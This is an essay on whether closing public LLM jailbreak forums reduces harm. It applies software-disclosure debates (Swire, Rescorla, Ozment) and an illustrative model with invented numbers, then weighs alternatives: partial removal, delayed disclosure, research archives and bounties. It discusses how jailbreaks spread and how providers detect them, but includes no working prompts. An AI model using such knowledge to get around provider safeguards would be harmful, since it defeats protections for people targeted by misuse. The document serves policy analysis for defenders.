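Fear of informers probably changes little on an open jailbreak forum, because members already know that the provider can read everything. Those who cared most about this, such as the users of the "Anarchy" prompts, had asked others to keep quiet as early as 2023. The fear should matter more in private groups, where people share jailbreaks because they think nobody is watching. A skilled member who stops trusting the group will share the next discovery only with a few friends or sell it to the provider through a bounty. The other members then lose a source of jailbreaks, but so does any observer still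 in the group.

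## When would closing a forum do more good than harm?

Computer security experts have argued for decades over whether people who find software flaws should publish them. Publication lets users protect themselves and pushes the maker to fix the flaw, but it also alerts attackers to the flaw. Jailbreaks differ from software flaws in several ways, but the older debate helps identify what matters in deciding whether to close a forum.

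### Swire's model of disclosure

The law professor Peter Swire argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" are each right in some circumstances. In his model, which of these contradictory slogans applies depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

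| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army that publishes a map of its minefield helps the enemy and gains nothing, because it can warn its own soldiers privately. Programmers who publish their code let strangers find mistakes in it, and attackers could often have found the same mistakes anyway.

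Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but it stops working once trespassers know where it is. Secrecy therefore protects a system least when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. People who attack chatbots can do all three. Closing a forum interferes only with their communication, which Swire noted took almost no effort on hackers' bulletin boards.

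A jailbreak forum helps both attackers and defenders, so it belongs with information sharing in Swire's table. Ideally, the information would reach only defenders. Swire concluded that secrecy works best when an organisation can identify its defenders and order them to act, while openness works better when the defenders are many strangers with nobody in charge. A large provider is closer to the first case, since its own staff can block a jailbreak. Academics, small filter companies and makers of open-weight models are closer to the second. The provider may therefore have little use for a forum post that is the only warning the others get.

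Security specialist Adam Shostack replied in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) that attackers' learning is harder to estimate than Swire had allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. He compared the flow of information to three markets: a public one, a restricted one for trusted defenders, and an underground one whose quality outsiders can't easily judge. Swire agreed that the learning is often hard to estimate, and added that there is less reason to withhold the rest of the information if attackers can manage with only part of it. By the same reasoning, closing a forum does little good if attackers already get most of what they need through private channels.

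### Rescorla's doubts

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 paper, Rescorla questioned whether finding and publishing flaws does any good at all. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and tells the maker, who publishes a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and attack everyone who is slow to install the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks, or an attacker may find the same flaw and use it privately for a while before it becomes public.

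Rescorla concluded that disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage,

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If p is one half, the private attacks have to do more damage than the public ones before disclosure is worthwhile. Rescorla thought p was low. Using a public database of flaws, he estimated that it would take about 2.5 years at best for people to find half of the flaws in a program, and he could not rule out that the supply was practically endless.

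The obvious weak point is p, the rate of rediscovery, which Rescorla conceded in a mailing-list discussion was an open question. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft had credited outside finders between 2002 and 2004. Fourteen of them, or one in 13, had each been reported independently by two or three people before Microsoft released a fix. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues) later found similar rates in a much larger set of reports: 8.6% for released versions of Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 9.3% for Firefox.

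These rates are too high to support the idea that rediscovery almost never happens, but they don't settle the argument. If p is one in 13, disclosure is worthwhile under Rescorla's formula only when private attacks do more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. But Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a fix, so p would be higher over a program's whole life. For flaws that their finders had kept secret, the research organisation RAND reported a rate of only about 5.7% a year and an average of 6.9 years before the secret got out, according to a press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint.

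### Why jailbreaks are different

Jailbreaks are usually easier to find than serious software flaws, so two people are more likely to find the same one. Nobody appears to have published how often this happens, though providers could calculate a rate from duplicate reports to their bounty programs, as Atefi and colleagues did for browsers. The rate is probably much lower for closely guarded subjects such as biological weapons, where a single jailbreak can take a skilled person days to find.

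A provider can also fix a jailbreak for everyone at once. Much of the public damage in Rescorla's argument comes from users who take months to install a fix, and he accepted that automatic fixes would make disclosure more attractive. He noted that the calculation changes if a company can fix a flaw without revealing it. Software companies struggle to do this because attackers can take a fix apart to see what it repairs. A provider can retrain a filter on its own computers without giving attackers a copy to examine.

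Slowing the spread of information helps more against jailbreaks than against software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws published in full with flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Full publication made attacks start earlier and reach more targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. An attacker who hears of a software flaw three weeks late can still find plenty of computers without the fix, whereas a jailbreak may no longer work by then.

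None of this helps with open-weight models, because nobody can patch the copies people already have.

### A simple model of closure

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The harm from jailbreaks in a month is:

new jailbreaks per month × users of each × days until the provider blocks it × average harm per user-day

A user-day is one person using one jailbreak for one day. Closing the forum multiplies the four quantities by a, b, c and s respectively. Closure reduces harm only if a·b·c·s is below 1.

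Suppose ten new jailbreaks appear each month, each has 1,000 users, and the provider blocks each after seven days. If the average harm per user-day is 1, the total harm is 70,000 per month. Suppose closing the forum cuts the number of new jailbreaks by 30% (a = 0.7) and the number of users by 80% (b = 0.2).

| | Jailbreaks | Users of each | Days | Harm per user-day | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
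| Forum open | 10 | 1,000 | 7 | 1 | 70,000 |
| Closed, same lifetime, more harmful users | 7 | 200 | 7 | 3 | 29,400 |
| Closed, longer lifetime | 7 | 200 | 30 | 1 | 42,000 |
| Closed, longer lifetime, more harmful users | 7 | 200 | 30 | 3 | 126,000 |
| Closed, much longer lifetime | 7 | 200 | 100 | 1 | 140,000 |

With these numbers, closure reduces harm as long as the provider blocks jailbreaks within 50 days. If the remaining users are three times as harmful on average (s = 3), the limit drops to under 17 days.

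The average harm per user can triple without anyone behaving worse, because casual users leave first. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 users are casual and do 0.5 units of harm a day each, while the other 100 do 5.5 units each. The average is 1. If all 100 serious users stay and only 100 casual users do, the average rises to 3, but the total harm from each jailbreak falls from 1,000 units a day to 600. Losing users can't increase harm on its own, whichever users leave. Closing a forum increases harm only if jailbreaks last longer, more of them appear, or the remaining users do more harm than before.

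#### When detection depends on use

A jailbreak's lifetime may depend on how many people use it. Suppose a provider notices a jailbreak only after seeing it 7,000 times, and each user tries it once a day. With 1,000 users, that takes seven days. With 200 users, it takes 35, so b is 0.2, c is 5 and b·c is 1. The jailbreak gets 7,000 uses either way, so the change in total harm depends only on a·s. With a = 0.7, total harm falls to 49,000 if the remaining users are no more harmful than average, but rises to 147,000 if they are three times as harmful.

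Deleting old conversations would make this worse. If the provider keeps them for 30 days, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, it would never hold more than 6,000 examples from the 200 users. It needs 7,000, so the jailbreak would keep working indefinitely.

Real detection is less mechanical. A good classifier may catch a jailbreak on its first use, and then closing the forum hardly changes how long the jailbreak works. But if the provider had been relying on forum posts, the jailbreak's lifetime could grow proportionally more than its number of users shrinks. The effect of closing a forum therefore depends heavily on how the provider finds jailbreaks, which outsiders usually don't know.

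#### What the model leaves out

The formula also assumes that each additional jailbreak does additional harm. If seven jailbreaks appear each month and each lasts 100 days, about 23 work at any time, but someone who needs only one gains little from the other 22.

Suppose the same people use every jailbreak and need only one that works. If new jailbreaks appear at random times, 1,000 people would have at least one working jailbreak on about 90% of days with the forum open, or roughly 27,000 person-days a month. After closure, the 200 remaining users would have at most 6,000 person-days, however long each jailbreak lasts. Closure then looks much better than it does in the table, unless those users are at least four and a half times as harmful. The true effect is probably between this estimate and the table's, since many jailbreaks work on only a few models or for certain requests.

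### Different kinds of misuse

Arnold Reinhold made a related criticism in a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla, arguing that Rescorla's paper treated attackers as one group when they include "ego hackers, petty criminals, and high-threat attackers". Closing a forum can affect these groups in opposite ways.

Closing a forum works best against casual misuse that harms someone else, such as making fake sexual images of real people, because the harm is roughly proportional to the number of users. Many other casual uses, such as writing erotic stories, do so little harm that stopping them hardly matters.

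Organised criminals have more reason than casual users to keep looking for jailbreaks, and they can buy access to a service such as Kriminal. Suppose closing a forum reduces the number of organised criminals using jailbreaks by only a tenth (b = 0.9), while jailbreaks last twice as long. Closure then reduces harm only if it also cuts the supply of new jailbreaks by more than 44%. That seems unlikely if the criminals write their own or pay someone else to. Petty criminals who depend on free prompts are more like casual users.

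The formula is unsuitable for rare catastrophic misuse, because one success may be enough. The relevant measure is the chance that anyone who would use a dangerous jailbreak gets it before the provider blocks it. If one reader in 10,000 would try to build a weapon, a post with 1,000 readers has about a 10% chance of reaching such a person. For a private group of 20 ordinary hobbyists, the chance is 0.2%. That figure doesn't apply to a group that formed to build a weapon, but closing a public forum would do little to stop such a group. These numbers are invented too, but they give a good reason not to post such a jailbreak publicly, even if the provider would block it within a day.

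For open-weight models, closing a forum can't lengthen a jailbreak's lifetime. It could still slow the spread of jailbreaks to new users, but it could also give developers less to learn from when they train the next version. Both effects are probably small, because people can download an uncensored model that needs no jailbreak.

### The best case on each side

Someone who favours closure can argue that many casual users will give up, while providers have enough other sources to block jailbreaks about as quickly as before. Even if most criminals find another source, protecting the people whom casual users would have harmed is a benefit, and a platform has no duty to host instructions for hurting people so that researchers can study the posts.

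The case for leaving forums open is that the people who find the best jailbreaks will continue in private, where a jailbreak may keep working for months instead of a week. Reinhold suggested that ego hackers might serve as "beta testers for IT security". On a public forum, they work for free and publish their results where every provider can read them. Closure also hurts small companies, academics and reporters, who have few other ways to learn about jailbreaks.

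The two sides disagree most about c, the change in how long jailbreaks last. A provider could estimate it by checking how it first learned of each jailbreak it blocked over the past year. The provider would lose little from closure if forum posts gave the first warning of only a few, but the case for closure would be much weaker if they did so for half. It would also matter whether those posts revealed new techniques or variants of known ones, since early warning of a new technique is more useful.

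### Alternatives to a complete ban

#### Removing harmful content but not discussion

A platform can delete pictures of victims and ready-to-copy prompts while letting people discuss what kinds of attack exist. David Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, similarly replied to Swire that people who favour disclosure do not want to disclose everything. Rescorla cites research showing that attacks stay fairly rare when only a description of a software flaw is public, and increase dramatically once someone releases a tool that exploits it.

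The gap between a description and a tool is narrower for jailbreaks because the tool is only text. A skilled reader could probably write a prompt from a good description, perhaps with help from an uncensored model. But most readers of a jailbreak forum come to copy prompts, so even a little work should put many of them off. Defenders lose less, since a company like Sangfor can write its own examples once its staff understand a technique. Moderators would have to decide how much detail is too much, and volunteers may not want that job.

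#### Delayed publication

Finders could report a jailbreak to the provider first and publish it after a set time, as software researchers have done with security flaws for years. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of such flaws, gave companies 45 days before publication, with extensions for difficult cases. According to research that Ozment summarises, immediate publication makes companies produce fixes faster but also leads to more attacks. In one model, neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy was best, and companies were too slow to fix flaws without a deadline. In another, the best deadline depended on the risk and the difficulty of the fix.

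Deadlines should be shorter for jailbreaks. Sangfor can update its filter within a day, so two weeks might be plenty for most. Once the provider has blocked a jailbreak, publishing it gives researchers an example and attackers little they can use on that service. But if it also works on other companies' models, those companies need time too. Ozment reports the same problem with software, where no deadline can guarantee that every affected company will produce a fix. Jailbreaks that work on open-weight models, or that give real help with weapons, should stay unpublished.

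The bigger difficulty is getting people to take part. A delay suits people who find jailbreaks and want credit, but readers who want a jailbreak that works today would go elsewhere. A forum with a two-week delay would probably attract researchers and some hobbyists, while the rest shared their prompts on Discord.

#### Archives for researchers

Before a platform bans a community, it could save the posts, remove usernames and let vetted researchers study them. This would be a good addition to a ban because it would preserve evidence that the platform would otherwise destroy, while doing almost nothing to help attackers. But the archive would be a poor substitute for a live forum because it wouldn't include jailbreaks developed after the ban, so a detector trained on it would gradually miss more attacks.

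Who runs the archive also matters. Swire (2006) pointed out in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that organisations decide what to disclose partly based on whether it will help their competitors. An AI company may not want to show how often its model fails, even if publishing the record would improve security. A university or the platform itself would have less reason to withhold it.

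#### Bounties

In 2001 Swire suggested that a defender might bribe an unusually talented hacker not to tell others how an attack worked. A bounty is roughly a legal version of this. It gives the provider an early warning and can keep the jailbreak from spreading, so it reduces the number of jailbreaks in circulation and how long they last.

Atefi and colleagues found that outside bounty hunters and browser companies' own staff reported different kinds of flaws, which suggests that a provider can't replace bounty hunters just by hiring more employees. But the flaws hunters reported also differed from the ones attackers exploited. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a provider should pay most for the methods criminals use, even when they are dull.

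Companies offer large rewards for certain attacks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's security bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings. That is more than three times OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

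Higher rewards also attract bad reports. Hale (2026) writes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated submissions. Jailbreak reports should be easier to check than reports of most software flaws, because a program can run each prompt several times and discard those that fail.

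Bounties suit dangerous subjects best, where a single jailbreak is worth a large payment and nobody should post it publicly. They work poorly against fake sexual images, because new prompts are easy to write and a small reward for each could encourage people to produce more. For that kind of misuse, a platform would do better to delete the prompts and pictures but leave up the rest of the discussion, which the provider could read for free.
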